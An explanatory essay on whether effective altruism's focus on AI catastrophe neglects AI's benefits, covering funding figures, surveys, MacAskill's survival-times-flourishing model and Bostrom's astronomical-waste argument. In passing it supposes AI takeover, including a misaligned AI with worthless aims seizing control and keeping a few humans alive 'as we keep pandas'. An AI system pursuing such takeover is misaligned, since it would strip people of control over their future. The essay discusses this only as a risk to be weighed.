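# Does effective altruism's focus on AI catastrophe neglect the benefits of a well-managed transition?

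## What the dispute is about

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money and careers. Many of its members now work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of those who do are trying to prevent a catastrophe, such as human extinction, a takeover by AI systems, or a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Critics object that this is not enough, because AI might also end most disease and poverty, and avoiding catastrophe may not be sufficient to bring about those benefits. Some of these critics belong to the movement, while others want it to end. They disagree about what the benefits of AI are, which is one reason the debate tends to make little progress.

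### How effective altruists choose problems

Nolan and Forlini, in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), date the movement from 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. A 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer, best known for a thought experiment, anticipated the idea. Singer argued that someone who walks past a pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins a good suit, and asked why the duty should vanish when the child is far away. The Oxford group added numerical comparisons of charities. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls their finding that some charities are hundreds of times as effective as others. Interviewed by Mounk, in *William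 MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill called the founding idea uncontroversial and said the real disagreements are over which causes, charities and careers it implies. The dispute over AI is one of these disagreements.

Effective altruists rank problems by three tests, summarised in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026): scale (how big the problem is), tractability (how far additional effort would go towards solving it) and neglectedness (how few people already work on it). Neglectedness is the least intuitive test, and it rests on diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field take the easiest and most useful work, while the ten-thousandth changes very little, so a huge problem can be a poor place for the next dollar if many people already work on it. Applied to AI, the test seems to favour work on safety, because companies have an obvious commercial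 reason to build products that people want and a weaker one to prevent harms that would fall on everybody. An effective altruist who reasons this way will leave the benefits to the companies. Much of the dispute is about whether that inference is sound.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Not every effective altruist holds it. Its main argument is that if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) illustrates this with three pages of small human figures, each representing 10 billion people. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, in The New Republic, treats the illustration with some mockery. As Singer explains, some effective altruists conclude that the loss of all future generations would be far worse than any nearer harm, and that preventing it should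 come first.

Longtermists also fear outcomes other than extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into use, defined it in a 2013 paper as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. He distinguished four ways this could happen: humanity might die out, survive but never develop the technology it could have, develop that technology but use it badly and irreversibly, or begin well and ruin things later. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also warns, in a passage reproduced in Science and Culture Today's *As an Approach to Ethics, Longtermerism Makes No Sense* (2026), that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander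 our legacy".

A permanent failure to reach the upside already falls under both definitions, so an effective altruist can fairly answer the critics that preventing existential catastrophe includes securing a good future. But Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be drastic, and it is unclear whether a safe, comfortable future with a third of the value it might have had would qualify. It is therefore also unclear whether such a future is covered by maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. People may also define existential catastrophe broadly but work mainly on the narrowest part of it.

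### Why the question is pressing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best of them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Nobody knows how much such a loop would speed up progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers said the pace could increase anywhere from twofold to twentyfold, while Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has considered a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

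There is now some evidence of the loop's early stages. On 5 November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published the results of eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 times), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Human researchers still direct the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check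 most of the case. If the estimate is roughly right, though, people have less time than they thought to make AI safe and to decide what they want from it.

### Three meanings of "upside"

When people in this dispute talk about the upside of AI, some mean health and wealth for people now alive. In *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on effective altruism's online forum, Rudolf and Florence write that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and they want medicine to be able to cure every cause of death as soon as possible. If this is the upside, delay means more deaths. Critics who think effective altruists neglect people now alive need not think they also neglect the distant future. The reviewer in The New Republic, for example, reads longtermism as demanding sacrifices in the present so that our remote descendants can conquer the cosmos, and thinks its adherents give the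 distant future far too much attention.

Others are thinking of gains that are widely shared. A cure can add to the world's wealth but do little for its health if most patients cannot afford it. Rudolf and Florence observe that national power in the industrial economy happened to depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class, which gave rulers a reason to share the gains; an economy that runs on AI labour may give them no such reason. Someone who expects drug companies and AI firms to produce the cures without help from philanthropists will deny that effective altruism neglects total health and wealth. She may still agree that it neglects how widely they are shared, because firms do not profit from supplying people who cannot pay.

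"Benefits" can also mean a long-run future close to the best possible one, measured over centuries or longer and over whatever beings then exist. In this sense, the accusation can be the opposite of The New Republic's, that effective altruists have thought too little about what a good distant future would contain. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement with its record of helping people now alive: bednets, malaria medicine, vitamin A, early money for the campaign to build more housing, and about 340,000 lives saved, as estimated by the charity evaluator GiveWell. A reader could accept all of this and still make that accusation. The record also doesn't answer critics who say the movement neglects AI's benefits for people now alive, because none of it concerns AI.

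### The charge from officials and technology optimists

The argument became political in September 2026. An Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism by name. Nolan and Forlini report that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and that his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Trump told an audience the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. Khaleej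 Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions a memo circulated in the White House that included the complaint that effective altruists prefer "shrimp over families", a dig at their work on animal welfare. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused the movement of spreading unfounded panic to wrest control of AI from ordinary Americans.

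Very little of this concerns the benefits of AI. Nolan and Forlini trace the attack to a wish to prevent regulation, fear of losing ground to China, and worry about a stock market that AI shares have lifted. The partisan press states the charge more plainly. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* lists "the future of economic abundance" first among the things at stake if the "doomers" succeed in slowing AI. Trump implies something similar when he describes AI as the next Industrial Revolution or internet, only larger, in a post that appears in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

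The argument is that AI's benefits are enormous, that they will come on their own if nobody interferes, and that effective altruists interfere. This is a charge of obstruction, not neglect. The most important difference is that people who complain of neglect deny that the benefits will come on their own. An official who is right about obstruction therefore doesn't support an insider who wants more work on the upside, and if anything undercuts him, because the benefits would come without that work.

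People who want to slow AI can still imagine it going well. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader republished by Hindustan Times, notes that leading effective altruists acknowledge that AI may prove hugely benign, but want to slow it anyway to lower the odds of a machine running amok. The leader also criticises the movement, but argues that the political attack is too crude. Singer points out that Amodei's essay dwelt on AI's great benefits as well as its harms, though people dispute whether Amodei speaks for effective altruism. Scribner writes that he has never identified as an effective altruist, while Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's fiercest critics, counts him among its first members.

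### The charge from inside

Rudolf and Florence make the complaint about neglect from within, and with more care. Early thinkers about AI had grand visions, they write, and the field of AI safety grew out of a mailing list whose members hoped to bring about an intelligence explosion and settle the universe. As the technology drew nearer, the visions became more modest. They suggest three reasons. People who think extinction is likely concentrate on avoiding it. People who work on policy avoid talking about radical benefits because it makes them look weird. And recent progress in machine learning has drawn researchers towards concrete experiments and away from speculation.

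They also criticize the optimists. They think the "e/acc" (effective accelerationist) movement, which wants AI to advance as fast as it can, is right about growth and energy, but its idea of a radical future seems to them to stop at profitable start-ups. Their own list of benefits includes AI that handles taxes and parcel returns, a personal tutor and an expert adviser for everyone, easier negotiation between firms and even between hostile states, and faster science. They add that AI could take over innovation when the human population begins to decline.

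Rudolf and Florence argue that describing such visions matters partly because fear of an outcome can help bring it about. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those who predict AI doom, got him interested in the subject. Language models also learn from what people write about AI, including gloomy predictions. These examples are suggestive but anecdotal. The essay's claim that the visions have shrunk rests on the writers' own knowledge of the field. They do not count essays, grants or careers, so judging how far the claim is true requires other evidence. Some of their support for the upside is also thin. They report a correlation of 0.79 between a country's income per head (on a logarithmic scale) and its people's satisfaction with life, but a comparison between countries cannot by itself show that more wealth would make any one of them happier.

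Their most useful concession is that technology that ended scarcity would not guarantee a happy world, because politics and conflict could still spoil it. They describe a world that avoids every existential risk, but where people gradually turn to artificial friends, stop having children and read little except persuasion written by machines. Their complaint is therefore about more than mood. If they are right, avoiding catastrophe leaves a large part of the work undone.

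### The opposite charge

Torres, once a believer in longtermism, thinks the movement is too utopian. In a 2022 Salon article, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length, Torres pointed out that many of longtermism's founding texts present a future of "posthumans" as desirable. These are immortal, superintelligent beings who fully control their emotions. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", one such being writes to the present and describes lives of "surpassing bliss and delight". Ord holds that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond present-day humanity. Bostrom also imagines trillions of digital people living happily in computer simulations. Torres finds this sinister, partly because the promise of such a future can seem to excuse almost any sacrifice made to reach it. The Swaddle's *How ‘Longtermism’ Is Helping the Tech Elite Justify Ruining the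 World* raises a similar worry and singles out Bostrom's remark that the breakdown of global civilisation could be "a potentially recoverable setback". His definition does imply this, since a disaster from which humanity recovers leaves its potential intact, however many people it kills.

Torres renewed the attack in September 2026 with *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, which calls the movement "a dangerous cult". The White House memo used much the same insult, for nearly opposite reasons. The article dwells on the movement's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency financier now in prison for fraud, and its purchase of an $18.5 million property in Oxfordshire. This conduct may be a good reason to distrust effective altruists, but it is little evidence of whether they think too much or too little about the benefits of AI.

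A movement can be guilty of both utopianism and neglecting the upside if utopia appears in its books as the reason extinction would be so terrible, but plays no part in its daily work. Torres draws evidence from the books, while Rudolf and Florence describe the work. The two criticisms do conflict over what the movement should do next. More effort on a good long-run future would please the insiders but confirm Torres's fears, because Torres objects to the kind of future they want. That objection doesn't apply to work on health and on sharing wealth, which is another reason to keep the meanings of "upside" separate.

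Whether the charge of neglect holds depends on three questions of fact and judgement. The first is whether the benefits of a well-managed transition are still neglected once the money and effort of companies and governments are counted along with those of effective altruists. The second is whether a world that avoided catastrophe would reach health, shared wealth and a good distant future without anyone planning for them. MacAskill's comparison of the value of survival with the value of flourishing depends largely on the answer. The third is whether anyone now living can improve the outcome if those benefits would not arrive anyway.

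## What effective altruists fund, work on and believe

Effective altruists have no common budget. The closest thing to one is the grant record of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and a growing sum from other donors. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. But no other donor spends nearly as much on AI safety, so if the movement neglects AI's benefits, that should be visible in Coefficient Giving's grants.

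### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. In March 2026, its chief executive had written that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. These totals cover technical research on AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), but may leave out some AI policy grants. The compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory of donors, counted about $400 million in public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds for 2025.

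The grants Coefficient Giving highlights are for making AI safer or tracking its progress. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety research. Epoch's new work on the economics of AI, which might help someone plan for abundance, is about as close as these grants come to addressing the benefits of AI.

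Biosecurity funding has grown from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* acknowledges that AI could transform human health, then immediately turns to the threats that the funding is meant to address, such as viruses engineered with AI tools. Some of this work would do good even if no such virus ever appeared. Olvera mentions germ-killing ultraviolet lights, which might also reduce colds and flu.

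Effective altruists still give a great deal to health and poverty. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that it approved more than $400 million in 2025 to improve the lives of people and farm animals, but does not divide the total between the two. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and had passed $400 million again by July 2026. It expects to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The two organisations' figures cannot be added together, because Coefficient Giving gives partly through GiveWell. Even so, effective altruists will probably spend about as much on poor people's health in 2026 as on AI safety, which suggests that the movement has not given up everything else for AI.

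Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* describes a fund for prosperity with at least $120 million to spend over three years. The Abundance and Growth Fund supports campaigns to build more housing, reforms to science funding, cleaner and more plentiful energy, and faster clinical trials. Open Philanthropy had already given almost $27 million for housing reform. The description doesn't mention AI, but some of the work could matter a great deal to AI's benefits, since even a drug that an AI system designs in a week has to go through trials that take years.

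The closest match to what the critics want is a June 2026 call for proposals on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI". Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists its budget as $10–30 million. The call funds research, policy and fieldbuilding to help ensure that AI improves health and wellbeing, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries, and is expressly not meant for developing new AI tools. The top of that budget range is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in the same year. That small share is a fair indication of how recently the movement began working on how AI's benefits reach the poor.

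Other donors have similar priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that starts with about $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is a partial exception. Most of that fund's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, but his stated priorities include AI for health care and AI that assists human intelligence.

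### What surveys can and cannot show

Grants reflect the judgement of a few wealthy people and their staff. The best source for the wider movement's opinions is the EA Survey. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports how about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale, from giving it no resources to making it the top priority. About 35% rated AI risks a top priority, and 30% gave global health and poverty that rating. Around 70% put each of these causes at or near the top. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next.

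On average, respondents also allocated 37% of the movement's resources to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. People who described themselves as highly engaged allocated 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while the less engaged allocated 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Respondents were split over whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and their average answer was near neutral.

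We can't tell from this how many effective altruists want more work on AI's benefits, because Pedersen and Moss did not ask. Their list of causes includes "AI risks" but not AI's potential. The longtermist category expressly includes global catastrophic risks, so people who want to prevent extinction and people who want to improve the futures in which we survive would both have put their percentages there. The omission slightly supports the critics, because people who design a questionnaire list the causes they expect respondents to recognise.

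A smaller survey does separate the two. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, questioned people who were about to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) rated whether the community tackling existential risks should, on the current margin, direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest average, +0.78, went to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. "Better futures" work scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the field's traditional concern, scored −0.14, though respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards fewer.

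Many of these people evidently take the risk of catastrophe very seriously and still think the next dollar should go elsewhere. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Nine of the 59 put it at 70% or more, which fits Olvera's impression that those who think doom is more likely than not are a loud minority.

The survey result may not be reliable. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from a single cluster of opinion, perhaps 30% of all thinking about existential risk, and had circulated memos arguing for the conclusion the survey found. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the attendees themselves had voted those memos up. The question was also ambiguous, because respondents who imagined a growing budget could vote for more of everything, while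 those who imagined a fixed one had to cut something to be consistent. Respondents may also have disagreed about what "better futures" covers, since one of them counted the welfare of digital minds as part of it.

### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, makes the most prominent case for a wider agenda in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers. He argues that effective altruism should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI. He thinks some people are mistaken to regard it as a legacy movement that AI safety has superseded, and others to want it to return to global health and animals. He suggests that about 15% of its members should work mainly outside the established causes, rising to 30% or more, and that half of its public debate online should be about making the transition go well.

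His additional causes include the character of AI systems (how they ought to behave), their welfare and their legal rights; mass persuasion by AI; AI-assisted coups; the preservation of democracy; and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as machines take over the work of running society. He also lists the governance of space, the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and AI that helps people reason, decide and coordinate. He thinks that AI-related causes outside technical alignment and biological risk are, taken together, at least as important as those two.

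Much of this list is still about preventing harm, and only the last item is plainly about getting something good out of AI. The list doesn't include curing disease or ending scarcity, although MacAskill says elsewhere in the memo that people who work on development should think about how the transition could benefit the global poor. He supports the charge of neglect if "upside" means a good long-run future, but much less so if it means medicine and wealth for people now alive.

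MacAskill's evidence that the new areas are neglected is more about careers than funding. A technical safety researcher at an AI company, he writes, might start on about $1 million a year, including equity, in a prestigious job, and several fellowships exist to train such people. Many of the other areas have almost nothing similar. That can change quickly, as one fellowship shows. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, whose first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and according to Coefficient Giving it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MacAskill compares the new areas to AI takeover risk in about 2014, before such programmes existed. He admits that the new areas could not yet absorb many people, and expects most of those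 interested to pursue other careers for now and switch when the areas are more developed.

Wei Dai, who has written about these questions for many years, replied that he doubts anyone can solve the new problems in time without pausing AI development, probably for decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems, for example, may require understanding consciousness, something philosophers have long tried to do. He adds that a movement built around such problems would fill up with people whose status and income depended on having answers, and who might resist a pause.

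MacAskill answered that the aim should be to improve the odds, and that short delays would provide most of the benefit of long ones. He suggested that the value of extra time rises no faster than its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount at most, and going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. Wei Dai disagreed because success may require solving several problems. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of length *x* is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). If *x* is in years, the chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if four such problems must all be solved, the chances become about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The numbers are invented, and neither man has data. The disagreement still matters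 for priorities, because on Wei Dai's view someone who cares about a good future should campaign for a pause.

Other replies were about who should do the work. A researcher on gradual disempowerment wrote that he would not want these fields to double in size if the newcomers were mostly consequentialists (people who judge acts only by their results), since that outlook could distort questions about culture and identity. Another commenter thought that MacAskill overvalued new ideas and undervalued the people already doing good on a large scale. MacAskill replied that effective altruism is about doing the most good, and that a movement with the wrong priorities achieves much less than it could.

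### Whether companies will supply the benefits anyway

Someone can accept all of these figures and still deny that they amount to neglect. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and data centres that AI needs, hoping to profit from better medicines, cheaper services and faster science. Governments also contribute. Donors to AI safety have far less. The rows of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Commercial spending of even $200 billion, the bottom of the range, would be more than a hundred times the 2026 figure.

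A simple model shows why an effective altruist would care about that ratio. Suppose the good done in a field, *V*, grows with the logarithm of the money spent there, so that *V* = *k* log *M*, where *M* is the money and *k* reflects how important and how solvable the problem is. The next dollar does *k*/*M* of good. If work on AI's benefits already receives a hundred times as much money as work on its risks, *k* would have to be a hundred times larger for the benefits for the next dollar to do as much good there. On this reasoning, a donor can be very hopeful about AI and still give everything to safety.

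The ratio is rough. The bulletin omits what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and some of its rows count the same money twice. Its 2026 figures include guesses, one of which simply doubles a donor's total for the first half of the year. On the other side of the ratio, data centres also serve advertising and office software, and they help create the risks donors worry about. None of these corrections seems likely to close a hundredfold gap, though together they might narrow it a good deal.

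A more serious difficulty is that the argument weakens as donors act on it. Coefficient Giving's AI spending will have grown about sixfold in two years. On the logarithmic model, the next dollar is then worth a sixth as much, unless the problem has become more pressing or easier to work on. Coefficient Giving believes it has. Emily Oehlsen, who leads its grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, expects transformative AI sooner than she did before. She also says that good projects are plentiful and that Coefficient Giving's impact is limited mainly by the staff time needed to assess them. She may be right, but these are reasons to think *k* has risen, so a donor who relies on them is no longer relying on neglectedness alone.

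The comparison also treats AI's benefits as a single field. Companies pay for benefits they can sell, and a lot of what people hope for from AI is hard to sell to those who need it. Medicine for poor countries is the clearest case. Coefficient Giving supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, which is mostly for children whose families could never have paid for its development. AI may make such a vaccine much cheaper to discover, but it won't give those families more money to spend on one. Governments have also been cutting development aid, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive.

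Companies also can't charge everyone who benefits from good collective decisions. A company can sell a minister an AI adviser, but if the advice prevents a war, the millions of people spared pay the company nothing. The company may earn more by telling its customers what they like to hear, and MacAskill worries about extremely partisan AI advisers that strengthen whatever their users already believe. Companies have little reason to pay for reforms that would help all their rivals equally, such as faster clinical trials, although an industry that stands to gain enough may lobby for them. People not yet born can't pay companies for work that would benefit them.

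When the benefits are divided up this way, some can turn out to be more neglected than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's funding call on AI and global health is worth at most $30 million, against more than $1 billion for AI safety, so within its own budget poor countries' share of AI's benefits gets less than safety by a factor of at least 30. The gap across all donors is smaller, because others work on health. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's compiler guesses that $250 million of this will go to AI safety, which would leave some $750 million for causes that include the life sciences and AI's economic impact. A defender of the present focus can also argue that a factor of 30 is small if an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly everything of value, which depends on how survival compares with flourishing.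 Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on "reason & democracy" alongside AI safety, but Coefficient Giving's published totals give no separate figure for such work, so it is difficult to work out a ratio for better collective decisions.

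## The calculation that compares survival with flourishing

The case for putting the prevention of catastrophe first rests on a calculation more than twenty years old, and MacAskill thinks that calculation leaves out most of what is at stake.

### From astronomical waste to maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He estimated that very advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that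 computers can host minds, he also made an estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which gave a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up technology. He reached this conclusion by comparing timescales. If people could live in the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and with it 1% of the lives. Cutting the risk of never getting there by one percentage point would gain 1% of the lives in expectation, that is, after weighting each outcome by its probability. Because galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom judged that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. People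 can realistically change the timing by only years or decades.

The enormous size of the total doesn't affect this comparison, because delay and extinction each remove a share of it. The size matters when someone compares existential risk with a cause such as malaria. The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, although Bostrom thought a weaker version of either assumption would be enough. He also acknowledged that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to want speed.

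Bostrom's conclusion also supports maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013. But the conclusion does not fully establish the rule, because in 2003 Bostrom compared only *when* people settle the stars with *whether* they do. He assumed that the settlers' lives would be worth living, and did not ask how much better one settled universe might be than another.

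Maxipok, the rule that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, needs an assumption that *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) calls Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures cluster at two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, with little in between, and that nothing we do can move an outcome out of those clusters. Similarly, a student who will either fail an exam or get nearly full marks should think only about passing, but if she might also get 30% or 60%, she should care about her mark as well. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many scenarios in between are about equally plausible. He leaned towards the first view, partly because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time.

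### Survival times flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) replaces the two clusters with two numbers. Survival, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that outcome, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*.

Survival in this sense requires more than living humans. If an AI system with worthless aims took over and kept a few of us alive, as we keep pandas, that would not count as survival. But a future with only 1% of the value it might have had would count, because Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, treats a future as a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

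MacAskill illustrates the model with *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which are close to his own views. He and Fin Moorhouse argue separately that *F* is low because the best futures are a narrow target and people may not aim at it. With these values, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

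In general, perfecting survival adds (1 − *S*)*F* and perfecting flourishing adds *S*(1 − *F*), so the ratio between them is

*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*).

MacAskill and Trammell's supplement adds a more cautious pair of estimates to MacAskill's own examples, setting *S* at 0.65 and *F* at 0.5.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
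| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The ratio grows so fast because it multiplies the odds of surviving, *S*/(1 − *S*), by the odds against flourishing, (1 − *F*)/*F*. In MacAskill's main example these are 4 and 9, and in the last row they are both 99. Someone who is optimistic about survival and pessimistic about flourishing can reach almost any figure, and the ratio depends on two guesses, since nobody has measured *S* or *F*. MacAskill and Trammell settle on something like 100.

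MacAskill also points out that a small improvement in flourishing would be as good as removing the risk completely. Removing the risk raises the expected value to 0.10. If *S* stays at 0.8, *F* has to rise from 0.10 to 0.10/0.8 = 0.125 to do the same, which means raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible future.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the forum post that launched the series, MacAskill warns that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. But it still holds at fairly high chances of catastrophe, because the ratio exceeds 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. The surveyed AI safety leaders' median estimate, a 25% chance of catastrophe, puts *S* at about 0.75 and the ratio at 27 if *F* is still 0.1. With the same *F*, the ratio is almost 4 at a 70% chance of catastrophe, and survival has more at stake only above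 90%. Below that, a pessimist needs a higher *F* to resist the argument. Many pessimists may have one in mind, since it is natural to think that a humanity wise enough to survive superintelligence would go on to do well.

### What a percentage point costs

Nobody can achieve perfect survival or perfect flourishing, so a donor needs to know what a small improvement is worth. With MacAskill's numbers, raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *F*, or 0.001, and raising *F* by one point adds 0.01 × *S*, or 0.008. A point of flourishing is therefore worth 8 times a point of survival, far less than the 36 times found by comparing the gains from perfect flourishing and perfect survival.

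Both figures are correct, but 8 compares one-point gains in survival and flourishing, while 36 compares removing 1% of each shortfall. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the second comparison. Survival is 20 points short of perfect, so 1% of its shortfall is 0.2 points. Flourishing is 90 points short, so 1% of its shortfall is 0.9 points. That is 4.5 times as many points, each worth 8 times as much, and 8 × 4.5 = 36. The larger ratio is relevant only if the same effort would remove the same proportion of each shortfall. Someone who thinks a point of either takes the same effort to gain should use 8, and someone who thinks points of flourishing take much more effort should use neither.

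Suppose that $100 million spent on alignment and biosecurity would raise *S* from 80% to 81%, and that the same sum spent on better institutions would raise *F* from 10% to 10.1%. The first adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to *S* × *F*, and the second adds 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. Survival work therefore adds a quarter more value, even though raising *F* to 100% would add 36 times as much as raising *S* to 100%. Here, survival work adds more value per dollar whenever a dollar raises *S* by more than eight times as much as it would raise *F*. I invented these effects and know of no measurement of either, but the example shows that someone can accept every number in MacAskill's essay and still fund safety.

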